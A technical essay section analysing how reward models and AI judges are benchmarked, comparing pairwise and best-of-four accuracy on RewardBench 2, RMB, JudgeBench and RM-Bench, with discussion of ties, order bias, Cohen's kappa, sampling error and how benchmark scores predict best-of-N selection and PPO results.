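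This is only an illustration, because the prompts and domains changed too, and a close match on the average can hide errors that cancel out. Eight of the nine stronger models that Malik and colleagues trained from Tulu checkpoints on data including the Tulu set did better than predicted, while the five models built on Llama Instruct or trained only on Skywork data matched the prediction or fell short of it. Content must explain some of that difference. According to the first leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face, many of its leading models were trained on unintentionally contaminated data, so new prompts could lower those models' scores in any format.

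Applying the formula to an average also makes the prediction too low. A model that scores 97% in one domain and 77% in another averages 87%, which converts to 69.0%. Converting each score before averaging gives 72.1%.

Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, pair accuracy constrains best-of-four accuracy much less tightly. If each of 100 prompts has one correct response and three wrong ones, a reward model with 75% pair accuracy gets 75 of the 300 comparisons wrong. It fails 25 prompts and scores 75% if those errors fall three to a prompt, but fails 75 prompts and scores 25% if each error falls on a different prompt.

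### A check on the same data

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports pair and best-of-four accuracy on the same prompts and responses, so the content does not change between the two formats. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles. A language model then wrote four prompts, each suited to just one of the responses. For a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

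Under this design, a reward model gains nothing by always favoring the same style. If it ranks the four responses in the same order for every prompt, it will be right on exactly one of the four prompts and on half of the pairs. The table shows five of the graders that Zhou and Li tested.

| Grader | Pair accuracy | Predicted for four | Actual for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 43.7% | 49.2% |
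| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging the whole list | 58.2% | 31.7% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, trained with DPO | 55.4% | 29.3% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rating each response | 43.8% | 20.6% | 20.0% |

Skywork's model drops 21 points when only the format changes. Still, it and nine of the other ten graders in Zhou and Li's main results beat the formula's predictions by 1.4 to 5.4 points. Their errors probably cluster, since a reward model that misinterprets a prompt is likely to get several comparisons on it wrong. If the same happens on RewardBench 2, the formula overstates the format's effect by a few points, and harder content accounts for the rest of the drop.

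### What the lower baseline buys

The formula supports the argument about room for improvement. A five-point rise on pairs, from 90% to 95%, becomes an eleven-point rise on sets of four, from 75% to 86%. The random error also grows, but by a smaller factor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one prompt gives about the correct response's lead is *P*(1−*P*), where *P* is the probability of passing. For a grader with 90% pair accuracy, that is 0.09 for a pair and 0.1875 for a set of four, so 100 sets of four are about as informative as 208 pairs.

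The argument about scores near the baseline is weaker. For a grader close to guessing, a pair is more sensitive than a set of four (0.25 versus 0.1875). The two formats are equally sensitive at a pair accuracy of about 63%. Sets of four are better for separating strong graders, and pairs are better for checking whether a weak grader beats chance.

### AI judges that compare two at a time

RMB (Zhou and colleagues) also reports accuracy on both pairs and best-of-N items. GPT-4 rated responses from 14 language models on a five-point scale, and each best-of-N item contains one highly rated response and at least two lower-rated ones. Average scores are about 17.5 points lower on best-of-N items than on pairs, and AI judges' scores drop more than reward models' do. The gap is widest on the harmlessness half of the benchmark.

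| Grader | Kind | Pairs | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | Reward model | 67.0% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | AI judge | 66.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AI judge | 65.3% | 26.7% |
| Tulu 2.5 13B | Reward model | 54.5% | 35.1% |

Llama scores almost 11 points higher than the Tulu reward model on pairs but more than eight points lower on best-of-N. InternLM2 and Gemini are nearly level on pairs but 20 points apart on best-of-N. This is probably because a reward model gives the best response one score and uses it in every comparison, so its successes are correlated, while an AI judge compares the best response with each of the others separately. If Gemini compared the best response with three others each time and its errors were independent, its 66.1% accuracy on pairs would imply 28.9% on best-of-N, close to its actual score.

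Unrelated errors may not be the only cause. Zhou and colleagues note that AI judges sometimes give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies, and one neutral verdict is enough to fail an item. They also suggest that AI judges trained as critics hold up better on best-of-N. Part of the evidence for that looks unreliable. On harmlessness, each of the two Skywork critics has a best-of-N score identical to its pair score to three decimal places, which seems more likely to be a copying error than a coincidence.

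### Showing a list or asking for ratings

RewardBench 2 offers two ways to run an AI judge, neither of which uses pairwise comparison. With the list prompt, the judge sees all four responses and picks the best one. With the rating prompt, the judge sees one response at a time and rates it with a whole number from 1 to 10. The highest-rated response wins, and responses tied for the top rating share the point. The list prompt is the default, according to the code's instructions as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

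Malik and colleagues tried both prompts and published each judge's better result, because researchers haven't agreed on best practice. Their results table doesn't mark which prompt each judge used, so two neighbouring scores may come from different tasks. The choice of prompt can matter a great deal for a weak judge. In Zhou and Li's results, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8% when choosing from a list and 20.0% when rating each response separately. Their formula counts ties as failures, which lowers the chance level for a judge with coarse ratings and may explain why Qwen2.5-7B fell below 25%.

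Stronger models also tie often. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, gave the official rating prompt to five OpenAI and Anthropic models with extended reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% when it rated each response once, and 20.4% of its results were ties. Averaging eight ratings per response reduced the tie rate to 4.5% and raised accuracy to 81.5%. Smaller models gained more, with GPT-5.4 nano up 19.1 points.

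Much of that gain may depend on the scoring rule, because Lail and Markham count every tie as wrong. Under the official rule, which gives up to half a point for a tie, GPT-5.4's single ratings would score between 71.7% and 81.9%, and its averaged ratings between 81.5% and 83.8%. When one response had the highest rating outright, the single ratings were right 90% of the time, so GPT-5.4's main handicap with one rating per response was the coarse scale.

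Ties are much rarer across the whole benchmark. A Stanford site hosts item-level results for 188 graders on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, and only about 2% of them are fractions of a point. Most of the graders are probably reward models, which rarely tie. An AI judge can give finer scores in a single run if the software can read the model's probability for each possible rating and average the ratings weighted by those probabilities.

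Some benchmarks drop ties instead of splitting the point. *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests video reward models on pairs, compares dropping ties with counting them as wrong. Only three of its nine models keep the same rank under both rules. VisionReward, which ties on 21% of pairs, moves from seventh place to second when ties are dropped. Dropping ties favors models that tie on hard pairs, so an accuracy that excludes ties should be reported with the tie rate.

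Several recent papers use RewardBench 2 prompts with their own procedures. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four responses and asks the judge to pick the best. *RM-OPD* (2026) pairs the correct response with each of the other three and requires the judge to get all three comparisons right. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs the same three comparisons in both orders. It records a win if the correct response defeats every rival, a loss if any rival defeats it, and a tie otherwise. The last column of the table gives the expected score of a judge that guesses independently at every step, as derived in the earlier section on judges with no knowledge. The score in the last row counts only outright wins.

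| Procedure | Source | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from a list | *Beyond Rubrics*, Malik and colleagues | 25% |
| Four ratings, ties share the point | Malik and colleagues | 25% |
| Four ratings, ties count as wrong | Lail and Markham | 20.25% |
| Three pairs, one order | *RM-OPD* | 12.5% |
| Three pairs, both orders | *Open Rubric System* | 1.6% |

### Order effects in a list

Four responses can be arranged in 24 orders, and a judge may favour some positions over others. Shuffling the responses is essential because the correct one always comes first in the stored dataset, as Lail and Markham point out. Without shuffling, a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%.

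Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, tested whether averaging over different orders of the responses makes list judgments more accurate. They ran the same prompt on seven orders of each list. In every run, the judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for factual reliability and ranked all four. A response's final score is based 50% on its average score, 25% on its average rank, 20% on how often it came first, and 5% on how often the judge marked it as suitably cautious.

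On 300 prompts from the Factuality domain, GPT-5.4's score rose from 84.17% with one order of the responses to 89.33% with seven, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 78.00% to 85.00%. GPT-5.4 improved on 30 prompts and got worse on 14. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. On 100 JudgeBench pairs, a pairwise version with a second check produced smaller gains of 2.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.2 for Claude.

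Huang and colleagues attribute a meaningful share of judging errors to judges responding inconsistently to order. Their comparison can't show how large that share is, because the baseline is a single run. Using seven runs also averages out ordinary variation between runs, and Lail and Markham gained almost ten points from repeated ratings that involved no list. Running one order seven times would separate the two effects. If the baseline used the stored dataset's order, any preference for the first position raised the single-run score.

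Response order doesn't explain most of the remaining errors. If GPT-5.4 had an 84% chance of being right in each run and its errors were independent, a majority vote over seven runs would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right only 89% of the time, so on many prompts GPT-5.4 must pick the same wrong response in most orders. Four rotations of the list would take fewer runs than seven orders and would put every response in every position exactly once, which seven orders can't do.

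### Questions with several right answers

The Ties domain tests whether a grader treats equally good answers alike. Its prompts can have more than 20 responses, so the code always has AI judges rate each response separately. The score combines an accuracy test, in which every correct answer must outscore every incorrect one, with a margin test, in which the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the correct answers.

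Suppose a reward model scores answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow. It gives "red" 8, "violet" 5.5 and the other correct colours scores in between, while its highest-scored wrong answer, "brown", gets 5. The model passes the accuracy test but fails the margin test, because the correct answers span 2.5 points and only 0.5 separates "violet" from "brown". Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps imply a 92% probability that "red" is preferred to "violet", but only a 62% probability that "violet" is preferred to "brown". A language model trained on these rewards would therefore get a larger increase in reward for changing "violet" to "red" than for changing "brown" to "violet".

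Malik and colleagues call the Ties score a weighted combination, but neither their paper nor the leaderboard's description on Hugging Face gives the weights. If the margin is measured from the lowest correct answer to the highest incorrect one, any prompt that passes the margin test also passes the accuracy test, so the Ties score can't exceed plain accuracy, whatever the weights. A guesser rarely passes the accuracy test, so the Ties domain can pull the chance level of the six-domain average below 25%.

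Coarse ratings can be an advantage in the Ties domain. A judge that rates every rainbow colour 10 and everything else 1 has no spread among its ratings of correct answers and passes both tests. Two versions of LMUnit, an AI judge, have the highest Ties scores in Malik and colleagues' table, at 90.1% and 90.6%. But coarse ratings don't guarantee a high score, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest, at 67.2%.

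Many researchers drop or change the Ties domain because it doesn't fit their method. Lail and Markham leave it out, as does *Beyond Rubrics*. *VERA* (2026) has judges select an answer instead of scoring them all, and warns that neither its Ties results nor its averages are comparable with published ones. Dropping Ties can change which of two judges ranks higher. Claude Opus 4 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.5% to 75.4% across all six domains but trails it 75.0% to 77.0% without Ties.

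### Results by domain

The table shows six of the 21 graders in Malik and colleagues' main results. "Instructions" is the precise instruction following domain.

| Grader | Instructions | Maths | Ties | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 66.3% | 77.6% | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% | 96.7% | 84.1% |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | 54.4% | 72.7% | 90.1% | 87.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 82.1% |
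| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 89.8% | 81.1% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 86.2% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4% | 75.0% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 75.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 96.2% | 93.3% | 73.1% |

Precise instruction following is the hardest domain. Skywork's V2 model leads with 66.3%, and the other 20 graders score between 35.0% and 61.9%. The paper's introduction reports that leading models score below 40% here and below 70% in maths, but its table contradicts this. Reversing the conversion formula turns Skywork's 66.3% into about 85% on pairs and Claude Opus 4's 41.9% into 68%, so even Claude Opus 4 is well above guessing. Each score has a standard error of nearly four points because the domain has only 160 prompts.

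All four responses to a prompt in this domain come from the same language model, so they tend to be similar in quality, and the only flaw in a wrong one may be a single forbidden letter. When Lail and Markham added a sentence telling the judge to check every constraint, GPT-5.4's score with single ratings went from 34.0% to 32.1%, a change within the noise. The same kind of addition raised its maths score by 12 points. With eight ratings per response, GPT-5.4 reached 48.8% in this domain.

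The best reward models score close to the ceiling on Focus and Safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, has the highest maths score in the table and one of the lowest Focus scores. An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* describes a method for retraining AI judges as they go, which improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge in every domain except Safety, where accuracy fell from 81.43% to 50.36%.

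Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3% on Factuality with the benchmark's own judging prompts. This is lower than the domain's construction would suggest, because Malik and colleagues had kept only prompts on which this model and GPT-4o agreed about which response was most accurate. The official rating prompt also asks about qualities such as depth, creativity and detail, which may lead the model to favour a richer answer that contains an error.

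The highest accuracy in Lail and Markham's tests is 85.8%. The judge, apparently Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each response eight times and was given a sentence on what each domain tests. Without that hint, Skywork's V2 model scores 84.7% over the same five domains when each domain counts equally and 89.2% when each prompt does, so which model is more accurate depends on the weighting.

The results in *Auto-Rubric* (2025) also need careful interpretation. The paper reports that written criteria raised Qwen3-32B's score on RewardBench 2 from 75.55% to 82.27%. Those totals match an average weighted by number of prompts, whereas the plain average of the six domain scores would rise from 70.9% to 79.4%. The Ties scores correspond to exactly 58 and 84 of 102 prompts, which suggests that they measure accuracy without the margin test.

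## Comparing scores across judges, benchmarks and papers

Researchers often list reward models and AI judges in the same results table even when the two were scored under different rules. Before comparing two rows, a reader should check how each score was obtained, correct for the score expected from random guessing, and allow for sampling error. It also helps to know whether the ranking would change under a different evaluation format.

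### Finding the protocol behind each row

*Open Rubric System* is a useful example because its appendix gives procedures that its main table leaves out. The system (OpenRS) uses an ordinary language model as the judge, with no extra training. For each pair of responses, the judge notes how they differ, writes weighted criteria based on those differences, and scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. A program then combines those scores into a preference.

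The main table lists versions of OpenRS alongside nine reward models. The reward models score each response once, while OpenRS makes several comparisons.

| Benchmark | What OpenRS does | What a reward model does |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 2 comparisons per pair, one in each order | 2 scores |
| RewardBench 2, sets of four | 6 comparisons, the correct response against each rival in both orders | 4 scores |
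| RM-Bench | 18 comparisons per prompt, nine pairings in both orders | 6 scores |

Rows can also use different averaging methods. In the JudgeBench column, OpenRS built on gpt-oss-120b scores 93.3%, and its developers report a lead of 11.3 points over the best earlier result, 82.0% for a judge called RationaleRM. The domain scores in the appendix show that the 93.3% weights JudgeBench's four domains equally, while the 82.0% weights each pair equally. With equal domain weights, RationaleRM scores 85.1% and the lead falls to 8.2 points.

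A model's score can differ even within one paper. InternLM2-20B has an RM-Bench average of 68.3% in the main table and 72.1% in the appendix.

On RewardBench 2, the number of attempts differs too. In Malik and colleagues' table, each AI judge's score is the higher of its results with two prompts, while each reward model had one attempt. If both prompts were equally good, taking the higher score would add at most about 0.7 points by chance for a judge like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A larger gain would mean that one prompt suits the judge better, and a developer who uses the other prompt should expect lower accuracy than the published figure.

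### What happens to contradictory verdicts

When OpenRS prefers different responses in the two orders, it labels the pair "Same". The paper reports how often this happens but not how it affects the score. On RM-Bench, the version built on Qwen3-8B labelled 15.1% of pairs "Same" and scored 92.4%. If those pairs had counted as wrong, it could not have scored above 84.9%. If they had earned half a point each, a score of 92.4% would mean the judge preferred the wrong response on almost no pairs, which is hard to believe. Most likely, the developers left these pairs out of the calculation.

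The table shows what the scores would be if the contradictory pairs were added back. The recalculated scores are approximate because the published scores are averages over domains.

| Grader | Benchmark | Published | "Same" rate | "Same" earns half a point | "Same" counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | RM-Bench | 93.0% | 7.4% | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 92.4% | 15.1% | 86.0% | 78.4% |
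| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | RM-Bench | 92.8% | None | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| OpenRS, gpt-oss-120b | JudgeBench | 93.3% | 4.7% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | JudgeBench | 91.6% | 6.3% | 89.0% | 85.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | JudgeBench | 80.0% | None | 80.0% | 80.0% |

On RM-Bench, the best version of OpenRS leads Skywork's reward model by 0.2 points in the published results but trails it by 3 points when contradictions get half credit. On JudgeBench, OpenRS scores well above Skywork's model under every scoring rule. The developers also tested a variant that rates each response separately, which is closer to what a reward model does. This variant scored below Skywork's model on RM-Bench, at 91.1%, but far above it on JudgeBench, at 90.9%.

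Leaving out contradictory pairs also changes the chance level. A judge that guesses at random is right in both orders on a quarter of pairs and wrong in both on another quarter, so it scores 50% on the pairs that remain. In sets of four, it prefers the correct response to all three rivals in both orders in 1 of 64 sets, and prefers at least one rival to the correct response in both orders in 37 of 64. If only these sets count, it scores 1 in 38, or 2.6%. A reward model that guesses at random scores 25% on sets of four.

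### Correcting for chance

The usual correction rescales a score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. If *p* is the score and *c* is now the chance level, then

$$\text{corrected score}=\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

A score of 75% on pairs becomes 0.50, and a score below chance becomes negative. The result depends on using the right chance level, *c*. GPT-4o's 50.86% on JudgeBench with the plain prompt becomes 0.02 if *c* is 50%, but 0.34 if *c* is 25%, the chance level for a judge that guesses at random in each order and must be right in both.

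Correcting for chance doesn't put scores on pairs and sets of four on the same scale, even with the right chance levels. Under the Bradley-Terry conversion, a grader that scores 75% on pairs scores 50% on sets of four. Its corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.33, although its ability is the same in both formats.

The mismatch arises because the formula assumes that, on each item, a grader either always picks the right response or picks at random. A grader that was always right on half the items and picked at random on the rest would score 75% on pairs and 62.5% on sets of four, and both scores would correct to 0.50. Real graders are often better than chance on an item without being certain to get it right, and each extra rival is another chance to get it wrong. In Zhou and Li's test, the scores of Skywork's V2 model built on Qwen3-8B correct to 0.40 on pairs and 0.32 on sets of four. The second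 figure is between the 0.40 implied by the formula's assumption and the 0.25 predicted by the Bradley-Terry conversion.

Many papers on AI judges use Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It applies the same correction but estimates the chance level from the answers themselves:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the judge agrees with the label, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the judge gave each answer at its actual rate but regardless of the item. Suppose 90% of labels are "A" and the judge also answers "A" 90% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so an actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44.

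On a benchmark where the correct response comes first half the time, *p*ₑ is 50% however strongly the judge favours one position. If the judge always picks a response, kappa is 2*p* − 1. Kappa stops measuring accuracy when the correct response always comes first. A judge that picks the first response on 99% of pairs agrees with 99% of the labels, but *p*ₑ is also 99%, so its kappa is zero. According to *Reliability without Validity*, the standard code for loading the first RewardBench for AI judges always puts the correct response first, so every judge gets a kappa of zero until the researcher randomises the order.

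Kappa can look low beside raw agreement even when the ratings are not unusual. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses of AI judges, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the gap to one rating category dominating the data. The two figures imply that raters would agree 51% of the time by chance. Two evenly split categories would give 50%, so a dominant category is needed to explain the gap only if the raters had more than two categories to choose from.

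The choice of measure can also decide which judges pass a test. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human annotators. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human ratings, but only 27 reached the top tier after a second test, which compared their kappa with the agreement among the humans. Correlation ignores a constant difference in ratings, so a judge that always rates one point too high correlates perfectly with the humans even though it never gives the same rating.

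### Raw and corrected agreement for 21 judges

The largest comparison of raw agreement and kappa is *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges in March and April 2026. It used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the labels are expert human preferences, and the 350 JudgeBench pairs and 2,981 pairs from the first RewardBench. The researchers ran every judge at temperature zero with the same prompt, and turned off or limited extended reasoning wherever they could.

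The first part of the study measured agreement, using one verdict per item from each judge. The second measured consistency by having 17 of the 21 judges repeat MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times, with the responses in both orders. The third tested all 21 for position bias and a preference for longer responses on MT-Bench. In total, the judges made about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. The table shows raw agreement and kappa for six of the judges.

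| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | First RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, κ = 0.511 | 96.4%, κ = 0.841 | 95.6%, κ = 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, κ = 0.489 | 95.6%, κ = 0.875 | 94.3%, κ = 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, κ = 0.465 | 66.4%, κ = 0.283 | 89.2%, κ = 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6%, κ = 0.457 | 81.2%, κ = 0.606 | 94.0%, κ = 0.879 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8%, κ = 0.430 | 86.8%, κ = 0.715 | 92.0%, κ = 0.834 |
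| Qwen3 8B | 81.0%, κ = 0.406 | 64.5%, κ = 0.289 | 82.9%, κ = 0.616 |

Averaged across all 21 judges, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. The researchers call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell responses apart.

Chance agreement explains only a small part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. The researchers put the chance level at about one third, because the labels are "A", "B" and "tie". At that level, correcting for chance lowers 85% agreement to 0.775, a drop of 7.5 points. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the study's raw agreement leaves out items that people labelled as ties, while its kappa appears to include them. If people labelled a fifth of the items as ties and the judge never did, 85% agreement on the others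 would give a kappa of 0.47, close to the reported values.

On RewardBench, where the labels are evenly split between two positions, the gap should equal the judge's error rate, since *p* − (2*p* − 1) = 1 − *p*. The average error rate was 8.8% and the average gap 10.2 points. The gap is therefore smaller on RewardBench mainly because judges make fewer mistakes there.

Kappa is lower than raw agreement, but using it changes the ranking of judges on a given benchmark much less than the size of the gap suggests. No judge moves more than three places on JudgeBench or RewardBench. The largest shift on MT-Bench is seven places, for Claude Sonnet 4. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest raw agreement and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest kappa. Items on which a judge declared a tie or gave no readable answer would explain this swap if kappa includes them and they make up about 5% of Gemini's items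 and 2% of Claude's.

Changing the benchmark has a much larger effect. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to fifth. These rank changes overstate the shift, because the two models' ranks on MT-Bench mean little. Their kappas differ by only 3.5 points there, about the size of the sampling error on one score, compared with 43 points on JudgeBench.

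The study's JudgeBench agreement comes from one order per pair, so it isn't comparable with Tan and colleagues' two-order scores. The consistency results allow a rough conversion, which subtracts half the share of verdicts that changed with the order. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2.2% of its verdicts, so it would score about 94.5% if it had to be right in both orders. GPT-4o-mini changed 38.0%, so its agreement would fall from 67.6% to about 48.6%.

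Repeating a test with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it chose one position about 69% of the time. The researchers recommend reporting kappa together with position bias and repeatability, on at least two benchmarks with different kinds of labels.

### Allowing for sampling error

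A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Items | Score near | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs | 50% | ±5.2 |
| JudgeBench coding, 42 pairs | 50% | ±15.1 |
| RewardBench 2 instruction following, 160 sets of four | 25% | ±6.7 |

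The two Skywork V2 models in *Open Rubric System* score 73.8% and 78.6% on JudgeBench coding, a difference of two pairs out of 42. The margin-of-error formula fails at the extremes. It gives a margin of zero for a perfect score, even though a judge that gets all 42 pairs right could still have a true accuracy of about 92%.

Correcting for chance multiplies the margin of error and the gap between two scores by the same factor, so it can't make close scores easier to tell apart. On pairs, a margin of ±5.2 points becomes ±0.10 on the corrected scale.

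Averages over domains are noisier than one would expect from the total number of prompts. In RewardBench 2, instruction following and Ties contain 14% of the prompts but contribute about two thirds of the sampling variance in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score, which has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points. Eight of the 21 graders in Malik and colleagues' main results score between 75.3% and 76.7%, so the order of those eight is weak evidence of which is better.

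RM-Bench needs a further adjustment because its nine comparisons per prompt are not independent. A reward model that misses a factual error in one version of a response will probably miss it in the others. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which tests judges on edited versions of the same sentences, accounts for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole items. It repeatedly draws items at random with replacement, recalculates the score for each sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of scores. For RM-Bench, each draw should take a prompt with all its comparisons. The 129 chat prompts give 387 hard comparisons, three per prompt. For a score near 50%, the margin of error would be ±5.0 points if all 387 were independent and ±8.6 if the three from each prompt always had the same result.

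The bootstrap also works for kappa. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives a 95% bootstrap interval for each judge's kappa and compares it with the range of agreement among five human experts, so that readers don't make too much of small differences between judges. *Reliability without Validity* gives no intervals for its agreement scores, on the grounds that the scores cover each full benchmark. That is reasonable for describing how a judge did on those 350 pairs, but a developer choosing a judge wants to know how it will do on new ones.

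When two judges have answered the same items, the comparison should rest on the items that exactly one of them got right, because checking whether their margins of error overlap is too crude. Suppose one judge scores 70% on 350 pairs and another 66%, a difference of 14 pairs. If the first alone was right on 27 pairs and the second alone on 13, two equally good judges would differ by this much only about 4% of the time by chance. If the split was 57 to 43, they would do so about 19% of the time. The published averages are the same in both cases, so item-level results are needed to tell whether the difference is likely to be chance.

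### Does the format change the ranking?

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 with other benchmarks using 17 reward models they had trained. One of these benchmarks was Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part based on right and wrong answers to existing tests and another based on human votes. RewardBench 2 scores had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 with scores on the other accuracy benchmarks, which suggests that testing with sets of four responses and testing with pairs rank reward models in much the same way.

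But the 17 models include the three weak controls trained on flipped labels, and a few extreme points can produce a high correlation even if the benchmarks rank the other models differently. Recalculating from the published scores without the controls gives lower correlations.

| Benchmark compared with RewardBench 2 | All 17 models | Without the three weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| First RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 |
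| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Two of the remaining models differed by 16 points on RewardBench 2 (49.8% and 65.8%) but scored almost the same on RM-Bench (66.3% and 66.1%). Both started from the same language model, but one was trained on the Tulu preference data and the other on Skywork's, which Malik and colleagues found especially helpful for the Focus and Safety domains. The content of RewardBench 2 could therefore explain much of the gap, even if the format had no effect.

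Scores on different benchmarks correlate less closely for reward models from other developers. For the nine models in the main table of *Open Rubric System*, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench scores is 0.71. It drops to 0.51 without Skywork's V2 model, which leads on both. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models.

None of these correlations includes an AI judge, so they can't show whether the rules on presentation order change how judges rank against reward models. Comparing similar content across formats is more informative. OpenRS and one of Skywork's V2 reward models both build on Qwen3-8B. OpenRS leads on JudgeBench by 89.5% to 73.4%, but the Skywork model leads on RewardBench 2 by 78.2% to 75.1%.

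That reversal seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the best-of-four format. In the maths domain of RewardBench 2, OpenRS leads the reward model by 92.9% to 77.0%, much as it does on JudgeBench. It falls behind on Focus, with 54.2% to the reward model's 96.4%, and on instruction following, with 26.9% to 49.1%. Some doubt remains because OpenRS's maths score may leave out contradictory sets. If it does, and these make up more than 17% of the maths prompts, counting them as wrong would put the reward model ahead in maths too.

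## Choosing a format for the job the judge will do

Developers use reward models and AI judges to pick the best of several responses, to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, and to compare whole systems. A model that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models on the first two jobs. The model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6%, ranked first at picking responses but third from last at supplying rewards.

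### Selecting one response from many samples

Best-of-N accuracy seems like the natural test for best-of-N sampling, because a single overrated response can spoil the outcome in both. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict success at this job. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the highest-scoring response. Across the reward models, the average result of these picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

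Malik and colleagues chose Tulu 3 8B SFT because it is a fairly weak language model. When they tried stronger models, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold on tasks that a developer's own language model already does well.

The wide range of reward models also raises the correlation. The recalculated correlation is 0.91 across the 17 reward models with published individual results, but only 0.65 without the three weak controls. The table compares four benchmarks on the other 14 models. Its last column covers training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. "PPE" here means the part of Preference Proxy Evaluations based on human votes.

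| Benchmark | Format | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly best of four | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| First RewardBench | Pairs | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human preference | Pairs | 0.88 | −0.29 |

Two pairwise benchmarks predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench 2 did. Fourteen models are too few to rank the benchmarks reliably, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. Still, these results give no evidence that the best-of-four format makes a benchmark better at predicting selection performance.

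RMB offers a more direct comparison, because its pairs and its best-of-N items come from the same pool of rated responses. Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five responses, either all from one language model or one each from five models, and measured the quality of the choices on separate tests of helpfulness and safety. Reward model rankings from the best-of-N items generally predicted the results better than rankings from pairs, and rankings from the first RewardBench predicted them poorly. However, RMB's leaderboard contains only eight reward models, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues left AI judges out of this experiment because including them would have taken too many comparisons.

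A set of four responses also seldom includes one that exposes a rare flaw in the reward model. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature, such as a stock phrase, that makes the reward model badly overrate it. Such a response appears in 0.4% of sets of four, 1.6% of sets of 16 and 6.2% of sets of 64, and the reward model will usually pick it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, note that rare misleading features typically show up when N, the number of responses in a set, is large, so they test their reward model at several values of N.

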